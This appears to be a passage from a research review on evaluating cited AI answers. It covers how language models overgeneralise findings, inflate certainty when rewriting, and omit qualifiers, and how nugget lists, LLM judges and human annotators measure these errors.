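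In the experiment on generics, by contrast, ChatGPT-5 was asked how best to report a treatment that had worked in a study. It chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 26 of 50 runs and "This study suggests" in the other 24. Only 6% of the people who made a choice preferred the generic. These choices don't establish how the model would summarise a real paper, though.

More recent models rarely widened the patient group when a test required them to quote their evidence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim. An LLM judge then labelled the claims that the quotations did not fully support. It found "scope inflation", such as applying advice for people with diabetes to all patients, in 3 to 12 claims per model, or 0.7% to 3.6% of the claims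 with a valid quotation. Claude Opus 5 had 9 such claims out of 645, and GPT-5.4 had 9 out of 527.

These low rates are compatible with the earlier study. Guidelines already consist largely of general recommendations, so the models had fewer single-trial results to broaden, and the judge looked for a wider population, not a change of tense. The rates may also be too low. Zhang and colleagues gave each faulty claim only one label, by far the most common being "unsupported addition" (87 to 387 claims per model). A claim that both added a detail and widened the population could have received that label instead.

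### Automatic detection

A strict verifier should reject many overgeneralisations, but it would not label them as overgeneralisations. Some newer tools look specifically for overstatement. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system of language-model agents that writes systematic reviews, scans its own drafts for 12 patterns of overclaiming. One is a claim that extends beyond the study population, such as "All patients with cancer should" when the study covered only one type of breast cancer. Another is a treatment recommendation that does not state the quality of the evidence.

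A detector can't judge the first of these from wording alone. "All patients with cancer should" is an overgeneralisation only if the studies covered a narrower group, so the detector also needs to know who took part. A sentence that omits a trial's duration may contain no suspicious phrase. To catch the omission, a detector would have to extract the population, dose, duration and comparison from both the source and the claim, then check whether any is broader in the claim or missing from it.

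*RIGOURATE* (2026) assesses whether the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction go further than evidence retrieved from the rest of the paper. Such a tool could flag an abstract that is too broad to rely on, even when an answer citing the paper repeats it faithfully.

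## Uncertainty lost in rewriting

A summary can describe a study's patients, dose and duration correctly and still state its finding too confidently, for example by dropping the "may" from "may slow kidney disease". Language models often change how certain a statement sounds, even when a user asks only for a paraphrase.

### How a text expresses certainty

Writers signal doubt with hedges such as "may" and "possibly", which weaken a claim. Verbs such as "suggest" and "appear" let them report a finding without committing to it, while "show" and "prove" commit them. Attribution, as in "according to one trial", ties the claim to a particular source.

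Counting hedges captures only part of this. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, asked trained annotators to read about 1,550 findings from news stories and abstracts and rate how certain each one sounded. The strength of the correlation between the number of hedges and these ratings was only 0.55. The sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" expresses strong doubt but contains no hedge from their list.

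Pei and Jurgens also labelled six aspects of a finding that can be certain or uncertain. Applied to drug X, uncertain versions might read:

| Aspect | Uncertain version |
|---|---|
| Number | "About 240 adults took part." |
| Extent | "Blood pressure fell moderately." |
| Probability | "The drug may slow kidney disease." |
| Framing | "We suspect that the drug slows kidney disease." |
| Condition | "The drug could help if patients can tolerate it." |
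| Suggestion | "Patients probably need a higher dose." |

Doubt about a probability or a suggestion was associated with a much lower overall rating, while doubt about a number or an extent made little difference. Deleting "may" therefore probably changes a reader's impression more than deleting "about".

In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) explains that the certainty of a claim's wording is separate from the strength of the evidence and from how widely other researchers accept the claim. It is also separate from whether the claim is true and whether the model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true. Sentence (3) of the drug X answer overstates source [1] even if drug X does slow kidney disease and a calibrated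 model is highly confident that it does.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of a text that they rewrite. Let *c*(*x*) be the certainty that text *x* expresses, from 0 to 1. For an original *x*<sub>o</sub> and a model's version *x*<sub>M</sub>, the difference is

δ(*x*<sub>o</sub>, *x*<sub>M</sub>) = *c*(*x*<sub>M</sub>) − *c*(*x*<sub>o</sub>)

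A positive δ means that the model's version sounds more certain. The certainty distortion rate of a dataset *D* is the share of its pairs in which certainty changes at all:

CD(*D*) = E[**1**(δ(*x*<sub>o</sub>, *x*<sub>M</sub>) ≠ 0)]

**1** equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the pairs. CD↑ counts only increases in certainty, and CD↓ counts only decreases. If 30 of 100 rewrites sound more certain and 20 sound less certain, CD is 50%, but the average of δ might be close to zero because the shifts offset each other.

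Nobody can observe *c*(*x*) directly, so Belem and colleagues had an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts. The judge receives them as Text A and Text B, without being told which is the original. It reasons about the wording of each, then decides whether A or B is clearly or slightly more certain, or that there is no clear difference. It repeats the comparison with the order reversed, because judges can favour a text for its position. If both verdicts favour the same text, the weaker one counts, and if they favour different texts, the pair counts as a tie. The two orders gave conflicting verdicts for 7% to 13% of scientific paraphrases and 10% to 18% of news-style rewrites, depending on the model.

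Belem and colleagues validated the judge by having 129 people each compare 20 pairs from a set of 240. Agreement among these annotators was low (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25), even though all of them had passed a screening test by matching the majority's choice on at least four of five examples. The researchers therefore used the average rating as the standard, and excluded each person's own rating when testing that person against it. On Kendall's tau, a rank correlation with a maximum of 1, the judge scored 0.47 and the average person 0.34. The judge was thus closer to the consensus than a typical annotator, but its ratings still often differed from it.

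In an earlier test, Belem and colleagues had models edit scientific findings to sound less certain, more certain or equally certain. They tried the judge on 100 pairs of each kind, using a simpler prompt with three possible answers. It recognised 99 of the decreases and 91 of the increases, but it also reported a shift in 13 of the 100 pairs that should have been equal, nine of them towards more certainty. Some of the slight shifts in the main results are probably false alarms too.

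### Why scoring each text alone misses shifts

Older classifiers score the certainty of each text separately, and a researcher then subtracts one score from the other. Belem and colleagues tested Pei and Jurgens's classifiers and one they retrained on data from *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*. The classifiers could detect decreases in certainty in the edited findings but barely registered increases.

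The scores barely rise when a sentence already near the top of the scale is made stronger. One of Pei and Jurgens's classifiers scored a sentence 0.997 when it said that findings "suggested the importance" of a disease process, and 0.999 when the verb was changed to "strongly support". Most readers would notice the difference, but the classifier had already labelled the first version as certain and had no higher label for the second.

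GPT-5.4 nano had the same problem as the small classifiers. When asked to score each text from 0 to 1, it often gave the original and the edited version the same score. A judge that sees both texts together can use one as a reference point for the other.

Even with separate scores, the retrained classifier found shifts in 29% to 42% of the five main models' news-style rewrites, while the judge found them in 44% to 75%.

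### How often models changed the certainty

The main experiment used 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for their uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased the findings and rewrote them as if for *The New York Times*. They also paraphrased the X-ray sentences and simplified them for patients. These are the distortion rates:

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Average |
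|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 49.4% |

One abstract stated that workplace culture and peer influence "appears to be" a significant factor in antibiotic decisions. Claude dropped the hedge when paraphrasing it, writing that such decisions are "heavily influenced" by these factors. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the scientific findings that already sounded confident. For example, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

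Most of the shifts were slight. If only the judge's "clearly" verdicts count, the rate for news-style rewriting falls from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. The lower range is a better guide to how often a reader would be seriously misled, because the higher one also includes slight changes in tone.

Belem and colleagues report that most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On the scientific findings, three of the five models fit this pattern, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, four models mostly raised certainty, including GPT-5.4 nano by three to one, while Llama mostly lowered it.

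The prompts may explain part of the gap between science and medicine. For scientific findings, the paraphrase prompt required models to avoid copying phrases from the original, which makes them more likely to replace words like "may" or "suggest". The X-ray paraphrase prompt had no such rule, and the simplification prompt required models to preserve all clinical information. Belem and colleagues instead suggest that the gap arises because models were trained on similar scientific claims but have no prior information about an individual patient.

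Larger models did not solve the problem. For news-style rewriting, the results were as follows, with decreases calculated as the difference between the other two columns:

| Model | Any change | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
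| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Rewriting commonly raises the certainty of statements, but not always. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it in news rewrites. In X-ray paraphrases, it raised certainty in 16.2% of cases and lowered it in 2.8%.

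### Possible causes

Shortening a sentence often removes its hedges, and shorter rewrites inflated certainty more often. But several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of news-style rewrites within one word of the original's length. Belem and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with each scientific claim. Agreement had almost no relation to how a model changed the claim's certainty, so the models apparently weren't just strengthening claims they agreed with.

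There are two other possible explanations. Models may have learned the confident style of science journalism from their training texts, though this would not explain the shifts in plain paraphrases. Training on human preferences may also reward answers that sound decisive. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which models came to favor confident wording after such training, but that work tested question answering, not rewriting.

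### Repeated rewriting and whole documents

In a further test, each model repeatedly paraphrased its own output, producing five successive versions. Most of the change in certainty for scientific findings came in the first version, but for X-ray sentences, increases kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Decreases stayed roughly flat for all models. In one series of paraphrases, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present".

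The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per 100 words, so more remained to be lost in later versions. Deep research systems may lose hedges in the same way when their agents condense one another's notes.

Belem and colleagues also had models paraphrase 500 whole abstracts and summarise each in one sentence. The judge matched each claim in the abstract with its counterpart in the output, then compared the two. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of matched claims, a lower rate than for single sentences, but increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These tasks are closer to writing a cited answer than the single-sentence ones are, but the figures are less reliable because nobody has checked the matching step against human judgments.

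### Prompts and temperature

More explicit instructions reduce distortion somewhat. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the prompts for scientific findings: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. Average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news-style rewrites. Only the instruction about certainty brought increases and decreases in certainty close to balance. Belem and colleagues conclude that prompting rebalances the errors instead of preventing them, but this understates the drop of about a third in news-style rewrites. They suggest that a verifier could compare several candidate rewrites with the source and reject those that change its certainty, but they did not test this.

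Limiting the model's task may not preserve the meaning either. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that models significantly changed the meaning of essays people had written in 2021, even when asked only to correct grammar. In their separate study of people writing with a model's help, heavy use led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question, so a model's influence can also weaken a writer's position.

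The evidence on temperature conflicts. Belem and colleagues did their main runs at temperature 1, where a model chooses each word partly at random. Switching to temperature 0, or greedy decoding, where a model always takes the most likely next word, increased distortion by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, mostly by making more texts sound more certain. But in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, temperature 0 made generalised conclusions much less likely.

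The two studies used different models and measured different things, since a sentence can gain certainty without any change of tense or patient group. Their prompts are another possible explanation. When a model summarises an abstract, the most likely wording may often be the abstract's own. A model told to avoid copying has to replace "may be", and the most likely substitute could be "is". Nobody has tested this explanation. Doing so would require applying both measures to the same rewrites at several temperatures. For now, developers cannot assume that temperature 0 keeps a text closer to its source in every respect.

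### Journalists and press offices

People also inflate certainty when they report science. Belem and colleagues put the human rate at around 30%, citing studies of press releases, news and social media, so the figure does not separate press offices from journalists. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions*, one of those studies, 33% of findings sounded more certain in news reports than in the papers, and the rate for tweets was almost the same. For news and tweets combined, the rate ranged from 29% in medicine to 44% in computer science.

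That study found that certainty rose or fell in 60% of pairs. But its annotators rated each sentence separately and agreed poorly (an average kappa of 0.20). Two equally certain sentences could easily receive different ratings, so 60% is probably too high.

Belem and colleagues provide a closer comparison with models. Their judge found a shift in 23.9% of pairs when it compared scientific findings with the sentences journalists had written about them. The lowest rate for the five models' news-style rewrites was roughly twice that. However, the journalists had more context and different aims, and some may have kept close to the paper's wording. A fair test would give people and models the same findings and instructions.

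Pei and Jurgens compared 6,586 pairs of matching findings and found that the news version was, on average, less certain than the abstract. Journalists more often expressed numbers vaguely, with words such as "roughly", but they also tended to drop the researchers' expressions of doubt. The result depends on a model that scored each text separately. Belem and colleagues found that related classifiers from the same project detected decreases in certainty better than increases, and a similar imbalance in this model could have skewed the comparison.

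### Abstracts and transcripts

Another weakness of comparing news with abstracts is that an abstract may be worded more confidently than the rest of the paper. Thelwall had the open model GPT-OSS 120B read about 14,100 articles from eight journals and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly each section stated the main result. In six of the journals, claims were weakest in the discussion section. In the humanities and social science journals, the sections differed little.

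No person checked these ratings. Thelwall considers a human check unnecessary because the question was how a language model would read the articles. But the experiment did not test whether a model that sees only the abstract writes a more confident answer. If the model does, a verifier that reads only the abstract would not catch the overstatement.

Summarising speech can make conversational hedges rarer and formal ones more common. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) used a small model, Qwen2 7B, to summarise the transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos. As a share of all words, conversational hedges such as "maybe" and "kind of" fell, while formal ones such as "possibility" rose by a smaller amount. Someone who checked only for formal hedges would conclude that the summaries were more cautious than the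 speakers. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, so the summaries had not simply become more assertive.

The change may still affect how credible a text seems. A second model classified 1 of the 64 misleading videos as sound when it read the full transcripts, and 32 when it read the summaries. The summaries also contained less emotional language and a larger share of institutional and technical terms, so the lost hedges may not be the cause of this difference. Some of the conversational hedges may have been verbal habits with no bearing on the medical claims.

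## Qualifiers, exceptions and contrary findings left out

A cited answer can mislead even when its sources support every sentence. Suppose a model corrects the faults in the drug X answer and writes:

> "In a 12-week trial of 240 adults over 65 with mild hypertension, drug X lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo [1]. It may also slow kidney disease, according to the trial report [1]."

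A strict judge should accept both sentences, so citation recall and precision are 100%. But the answer omits that nine of the 120 people on the drug (7.5%) stopped taking it because of dizziness, compared with two of 120 (1.7%) on placebo, and that the trial excluded people with diabetes. A 70-year-old with diabetes who read the answer could reasonably conclude that the trial included people like them and found no problems.

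Both gaps are material omissions. A sentence-by-sentence check can't reveal them, and the AIS rule against missing context works only if the annotator notices the gap. To search for omissions systematically, someone must first decide which facts the answer should contain and list them.

### Lists of required facts

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of competitions run by NIST, has used such lists since 2003. Each entry is a "nugget", a fact that an assessor can mark as present in or absent from an answer. A nugget is "vital" if a good answer must include it, and "okay" if it is worth including but not essential.

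Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, automated the procedure with a program called AutoNuggetizer. The competing systems had retrieved web passages and used them to write answers of up to 400 words to real Bing searches. Once an automatic judge has picked out the relevant passages, GPT-4o does the rest:

1. It reads the passages in batches and keeps updating a list of at most 30 nuggets, each 1 to 12 words long.
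2. It labels each nugget vital or okay, and the program keeps the 20 most important.
3. It reads an answer and marks each nugget as fully present, partly present or absent.

The main score is the share of vital nuggets that are fully present. A weighted version also counts okay nuggets, at half the weight of vital ones.

An invented list for drug X might look like this:

| Nugget | Label | In the corrected answer? |
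|---|---|---|
| Pressure fell 6 mmHg more than on placebo | Vital | Yes |
| 7.5% stopped because of dizziness, against 1.7% on placebo | Vital | No |
| The trial excluded people with diabetes | Vital | No |
| The trial lasted 12 weeks | Okay | Yes |
| 240 adults over 65 took part | Okay | Yes |
| The authors suggest it may slow kidney disease | Okay | Yes |

The answer contains one of three vital nuggets and scores 33%. Its weighted score is (1 + 0.5 × 3) / (3 + 0.5 × 3), or 56%. F1@*K* could not show this problem, because it counts supported claims regardless of which ones they are. But the nugget score depends on which nuggets are labeled vital. If the list had marked the dizziness and the exclusion as "okay", the same answer would have scored 100% on vital nuggets.

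Real lists differ in this way too. One TREC question asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. The automatic list had nine vital nuggets, and GPT-4o found four of them fully present in a sample answer, for a score of 44%. A NIST assessor edited a separate automatic list, which then had six vital nuggets, and found only one of them in the same answer, for a score of 17%. Both lists included "African rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts" as vital. GPT-4o accepted the answer's mention of taking captives to the coast as a match, but the assessor did not because the answer left out the forts.

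Such differences partly average out over many questions. Across 21 questions and 45 sets of answers, automatic and mostly manual scores ranked the systems similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.783. The average tau fell to 0.518 when Pradeep and colleagues ranked the systems on each question separately. The method is therefore better at comparing systems than at judging a single answer.

People may need to keep control of the nugget list. A fuller analysis, *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025), found closer agreement with human scores when the model only marked the answers than when it also wrote the nuggets. It also found that models tended to mark more strictly than the assessors, unlike in the slave trade example. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) includes results for 22 topics where people edited the nuggets and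 the marking was automatic. However, editing is slow, and in 2024 it took about an hour per question.

Nuggets are also not designed to catch lost qualifiers. At twelve words, a nugget has little room for a population, a dose and a duration, so it may itself be too broad. GPT-4o is instructed to prefer "more interesting information", which may not be what a patient most needs to know. The list of nuggets covers what a good answer needs, so it may lack an exception that appears in only one of the cited sources.

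### Omissions in clinical notes

Medical researchers often count omissions separately from other errors, because leaving out an allergy can matter as much as inventing one. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* compared summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the doctors' original notes for 100 emergency visits. Reviewers recorded inaccuracies, hallucinations and clinically relevant omissions as three kinds of error and graded their potential for harm. Individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, though a few may still have been dangerous.

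Counting hallucinations and omissions separately can show whether a system reduces one at the expense of the other. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a system of several agents recommending stroke treatment had lower rates than a single model of both hallucinations (20.6% against 33.6%) and omissions (24.5% against 38.5%). In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, clinicians gave notes separate ratings from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and patient safety. The model's notes came close to the physicians' on completeness (4.00 against 4.16) but were further behind on correctness (4.52 against 4.90) and patient safety (4.06 against 4.50).

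Few studies assess harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether LLM judges could take over the work of checking clinical notes for omissions. They cite three human audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. To create notes with a known gap, they listed the facts in a consultation's transcript, repaired the clinician's note until it contained them, and deleted one fact. Other notes had an added or altered fact instead. The main test used 293 notes with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration.

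Fox and colleagues tried eight simple judges, some told to check only faithfulness and others to check completeness as well. The judges rated the faulty version of a note below the intact one 79% to 94% of the time when the fault was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. These figures count ties as half, and 50% is chance.

A judge in real use sees only one version. The table shows how often four methods flagged a note with an omission, and how often they flagged an intact one:

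| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness and completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, scored 0 to 10, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the transcript's facts, then check each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that tells the model to list and check the facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

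Asking the judges whether anything was missing mostly made them flag more notes, whether or not the notes had omissions. Replacing the question with a list of facts to look for worked better because it gave the judges something specific to find. Even so, the best method missed almost two-thirds of the omissions.

The list may not fully explain the single prompt's success. That prompt had a reasoning budget, while the eight simple judges had none, and an earlier run of it without reasoning was close to chance at comparing versions (0.549). A simple completeness prompt with a Gemini model whose reasoning could not be switched off flagged 19.1% to 20.5% of the omissions and 0.9% to 3.6% of the intact notes. These results are not much worse than the step-by-step method's. Fox and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the subject, since one of the other judges they tested is part of their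 company's evaluation service.

People also miss omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. But the physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, so finding omissions harder to catch may be specific to models.

### Evidence that would change the verdict

*Beware of deception* (2023), a paper on fact-checking, defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly alter its meaning. Its example is the claim that electronic gadgets are mandatory for India's e-census, which omits that the government will supply them. The paper describes a system that detects half-truths using the explanations in a fact-checking dataset, then edits them into truthful statements. The definition suits citations better without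 "intentionally", since an omission can mislead a reader even if it was accidental.

Other researchers have studied missing information directly. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) removed pieces of evidence and compared how people and models judged whether the rest was enough for a verdict. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) describes a misinformation detector that infers what a news item has left out. The paper groups the omissions the detector identified into eight types, including missing comparisons, missing consequences and downplayed risks.

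These studies deal with claims and news items, but together they suggest a test for cited answers. Let *H* be a conclusion that a reader might draw, *a* the answer and *s* its source. An omission is material to *H* if

verdict(*H* given *a*) ≠ verdict(*H* given *a* and *s*)

For the corrected drug X answer, *H* might be "The trial found no sign that drug X causes side effects." The answer alone gives no reason to doubt this, while the source does. The formula resembles Metropolitansky and Larson's test of whether a claim has enough context, which also depends on whether the verdict changes. But the formula doesn't specify which conclusions to test, so the evaluator has to guess which of a source's endless possible consequences readers will draw.

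### Missing context in news answers

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. Among other things, they judged whether each answer gave a non-expert enough context and the relevant perspectives to understand it. They called an issue "significant" if it materially affected that aspect of the answer.

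Overall, 14% of answers had a significant problem with context and a further 31% had a lesser one. The sourcing column below covers unsupported claims as well as missing or unverifiable sources:

| Assistant | Significant sourcing issue | Significant context issue | Lesser context issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 15% | 23% | 36% |
| Gemini | 72% | 13% | 32% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 10% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 10% | 27% |

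Copilot and Perplexity did equally well on sourcing, but Copilot was more than twice as likely to leave out important context. A ranking by sourcing alone would not have shown this difference. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought Copilot probably left out more because it gave the shortest answers.

Some omissions removed a contrary view. When asked what China exports, Copilot cited an article about a radio debate between two opposing views but presented only one. Other omissions removed a qualifier. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of "the 219 analyzed extreme weather events" of 2024. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, of which climate change had intensified 25. That is 86% of the events studied, not the 11% implied by ChatGPT's answer.

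The EBU presents this as missing context, but a careful verifier could also mark it as an error, because the source does not say that anyone analysed all 219 events. Changing "analyzed" to "recorded" would make the sentence literally defensible, but it would still be just as misleading.

The 14% combines judgments by many journalists, and the report gives no figure for how often two of them agreed. Project teams checked the significant issues that the journalists reported, which should have removed some false alarms but would not have caught omissions that the journalists missed. The assistants have changed since then. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish repetition of the study with broadly similar results.

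### Relationships that an answer does not disclose

An answer can also leave out who is speaking. If it recommends a product on the strength of a review by a paid affiliate, the citation may support every word, yet the reader will take the review for an independent opinion. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose an audit for such cases. For each combination of question, source and answer, someone makes four judgments:

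- *I*: the source has a relationship, such as ownership or sponsorship, with the subject of the question.
- *A*: the answer adopts the source's claim.
- *M*: the relationship is material, meaning that it affects how a reader should interpret the claim.
- *D*: the answer adequately discloses the relationship.

Each judgment is 1 (yes), 0 (no) or unresolved. If all four are resolved, the result is

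*R* = *I* × *A* × *M* × (1 − *D*)

and *R* = 1 means a material omission. If source [1] came from drug X's manufacturer and the answer repeated its findings without disclosing this, the first three judgments would probably be 1 and the last 0. If any judgment is unresolved, so is the result. This prevents an auditor from treating a lack of information about a source's owner as proof of independence.

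So far, Zhou and colleagues have tested only whether their program follows these rules, using invented records that cover all 81 combinations of the four judgments. The program correctly classified one combination as an omission, 15 as not omissions and 65 as unresolved. A rule based only on citation support missed the omission. It agreed with the other 15 resolved cases, but only because omissions are so rare in the list.

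These results follow from the formula and could hardly have been different. Zhou and colleagues make clear that no person has labelled real answers with the scheme. Nobody therefore knows whether annotators would agree on *M* or how often such omissions occur. The program also takes *M* as an input, so someone else has to make the hardest judgment.

### What makes an omission material

Every summary leaves things out, so omitting a fact from an answer isn't an error in itself. Fox and colleagues accept that a concise clinical note may legitimately omit facts from the consultation. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* reports that simplifying a complex issue was more common in real news than in misinformation. An evaluator therefore needs a criterion for which omissions count as errors, and three are plausible.

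The test closest to the meaning of a material omission is whether the missing detail would change a reader's decision, but the answer depends on the reader and the question. A side effect such as dizziness matters to someone choosing a treatment, especially an older person at risk of falling. A trial's exclusion of people with diabetes matters mainly to them and their doctors. Neither detail matters to someone who only asked how many people took part in the trial. An evaluator could settle this by fixing the question and the intended reader beforehand, although a public assistant rarely has information about who is asking.

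**Does the source stress the point?** Position and repetition in the source are easy to measure and require no guess about the reader. The drug X source gives dizziness one of its four sentences, which suggests that a summary should include it. But a company's press release might mention side effects only once, at the end, and a summary could leave them out and still meet this criterion, even though that omission matters most. Repetition is also an unreliable sign of importance. In Fox and colleagues' repaired notes, 51.6% of the critical facts they examined appeared more than once, compared with 61.2% of the less important "supporting" facts.

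Asking whether an expert would require the missing information can reveal gaps that are not apparent from the source or to a lay reader. However, experts' own texts are incomplete. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public datasets and found a material discrepancy with the transcript in every one. In the larger dataset, 56% of discrepancies were missing facts. A model judged against such a note would not be penalised for leaving out the same facts.

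A written rubric makes judgments of importance more consistent. When two language models graded facts by severity without one, their agreement was barely above chance (kappa of 0.177). A different pair of models using a written rubric reached a kappa of 0.662. Two clinicians who used the rubric on different findings matched their earlier grades in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

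The reader's decision is the best definition of the three, and the other two are ways of estimating it. Before seeing any answer about drug X, an expert could write down that a patient considering a treatment must learn about its benefits, its side effects and whom the trial excluded. Graders would then all apply the same list, even if some disagreed with it.

### Length and support scores

A score based only on support does not reward an answer for including qualifiers, exceptions or contrary findings. The corrected drug X answer already has a citation recall of 100%, so adding another sentence cannot raise the score and may lower it. Under an all-or-nothing score like FACTS Grounding's, a single unsupported addition would make the whole answer fail.

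Nugget recall has the opposite bias. In the TREC results, longer answers tended to contain more vital nuggets, and a system could raise its score by including everything it had retrieved. The 400-word limit restricts how much a system can add, and a support check would catch invented additions, but a system could still bury the one important warning in the middle of a long answer.

However, Pradeep and colleagues found that answers of similar length varied widely in how many vital nuggets they contained. The corrected drug X answer has 34 words. Adding "The trial excluded people with diabetes. Nine of 120 people on the drug stopped because of dizziness, against two of 120 on placebo" brings it to 57 words and raises its vital recall from 33% to 100%. Removing the sentence about kidney disease then cuts it to 46 words without losing a vital nugget. Comparing systems at the same length, on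 both support and vital recall, would reward those that include vital facts and leave out less important ones.

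## How far the verdicts can be trusted

A score for a cited answer is only as reliable as the verdicts behind it. Researchers test automatic verifiers by comparing their verdicts with human labels, so labelers' mistakes and disagreements also limit what these tests can show.

### Why careful people disagree

Some disagreements result from mistakes. One answer in the TREC 2024 competition stated that the singers Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gave both ages, but the human assessor judged the sentence unsupported. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) found in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* that assessors sometimes overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. Occasionally they accepted a sentence that the passage did not support at all, perhaps relying on what they already knew.

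Other disagreements survive careful reading. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, identified 159 claims whose verdict was open to debate and sorted them by the main cause. In this table, the example about language comes from the drug X answer and the others are theirs:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the source is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | The claim gives a person's full name, but the source does not. |
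| Language: the wording has several readings | 29.6% | "Drug X lowers blood pressure" may describe one trial or patients in general. |
| Knowledge: the reader needs a fact that the source lacks | 20.1% | The reader must know that H₂O is water. |
| Numbers: the verdict depends on rounding | 10.1% | The source gives 1,000.3 and the claim gives 1,000. |

The remaining 2.5% had other causes, and a claim can have several causes at once. In one football example, the reader has to work out from the context that "United" means Manchester United and know that the club's nickname is the Red Devils.

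People who understand a text the same way can still differ in how strict they are. Another answer about Taylor Swift claimed that she had become less naive and "more discerning in her romantic choices". The passage quotes someone saying that she is "way less naive" now. The assessor judged the claim unsupported and GPT-4o judged it partially supported, while a generous reader might accept all of it as a fair inference. The experts in the AIS study were likewise stricter than the trained annotators.

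### Whether the disagreement is noise

If disagreement were only noise, collecting more ratings and taking the majority would remove it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether it is only noise, using 500 pairs of short texts from five entailment datasets. Fifty people rated how likely the second text in each pair was, given the first, on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". Removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

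Ratings that differ only through noise should scatter around one value. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski therefore fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture that could contain several curves to most of the ratings. They tested both on 10 ratings they had held back. If an extra curve only fit noise in the first set, it should not help predict the held-back ratings.

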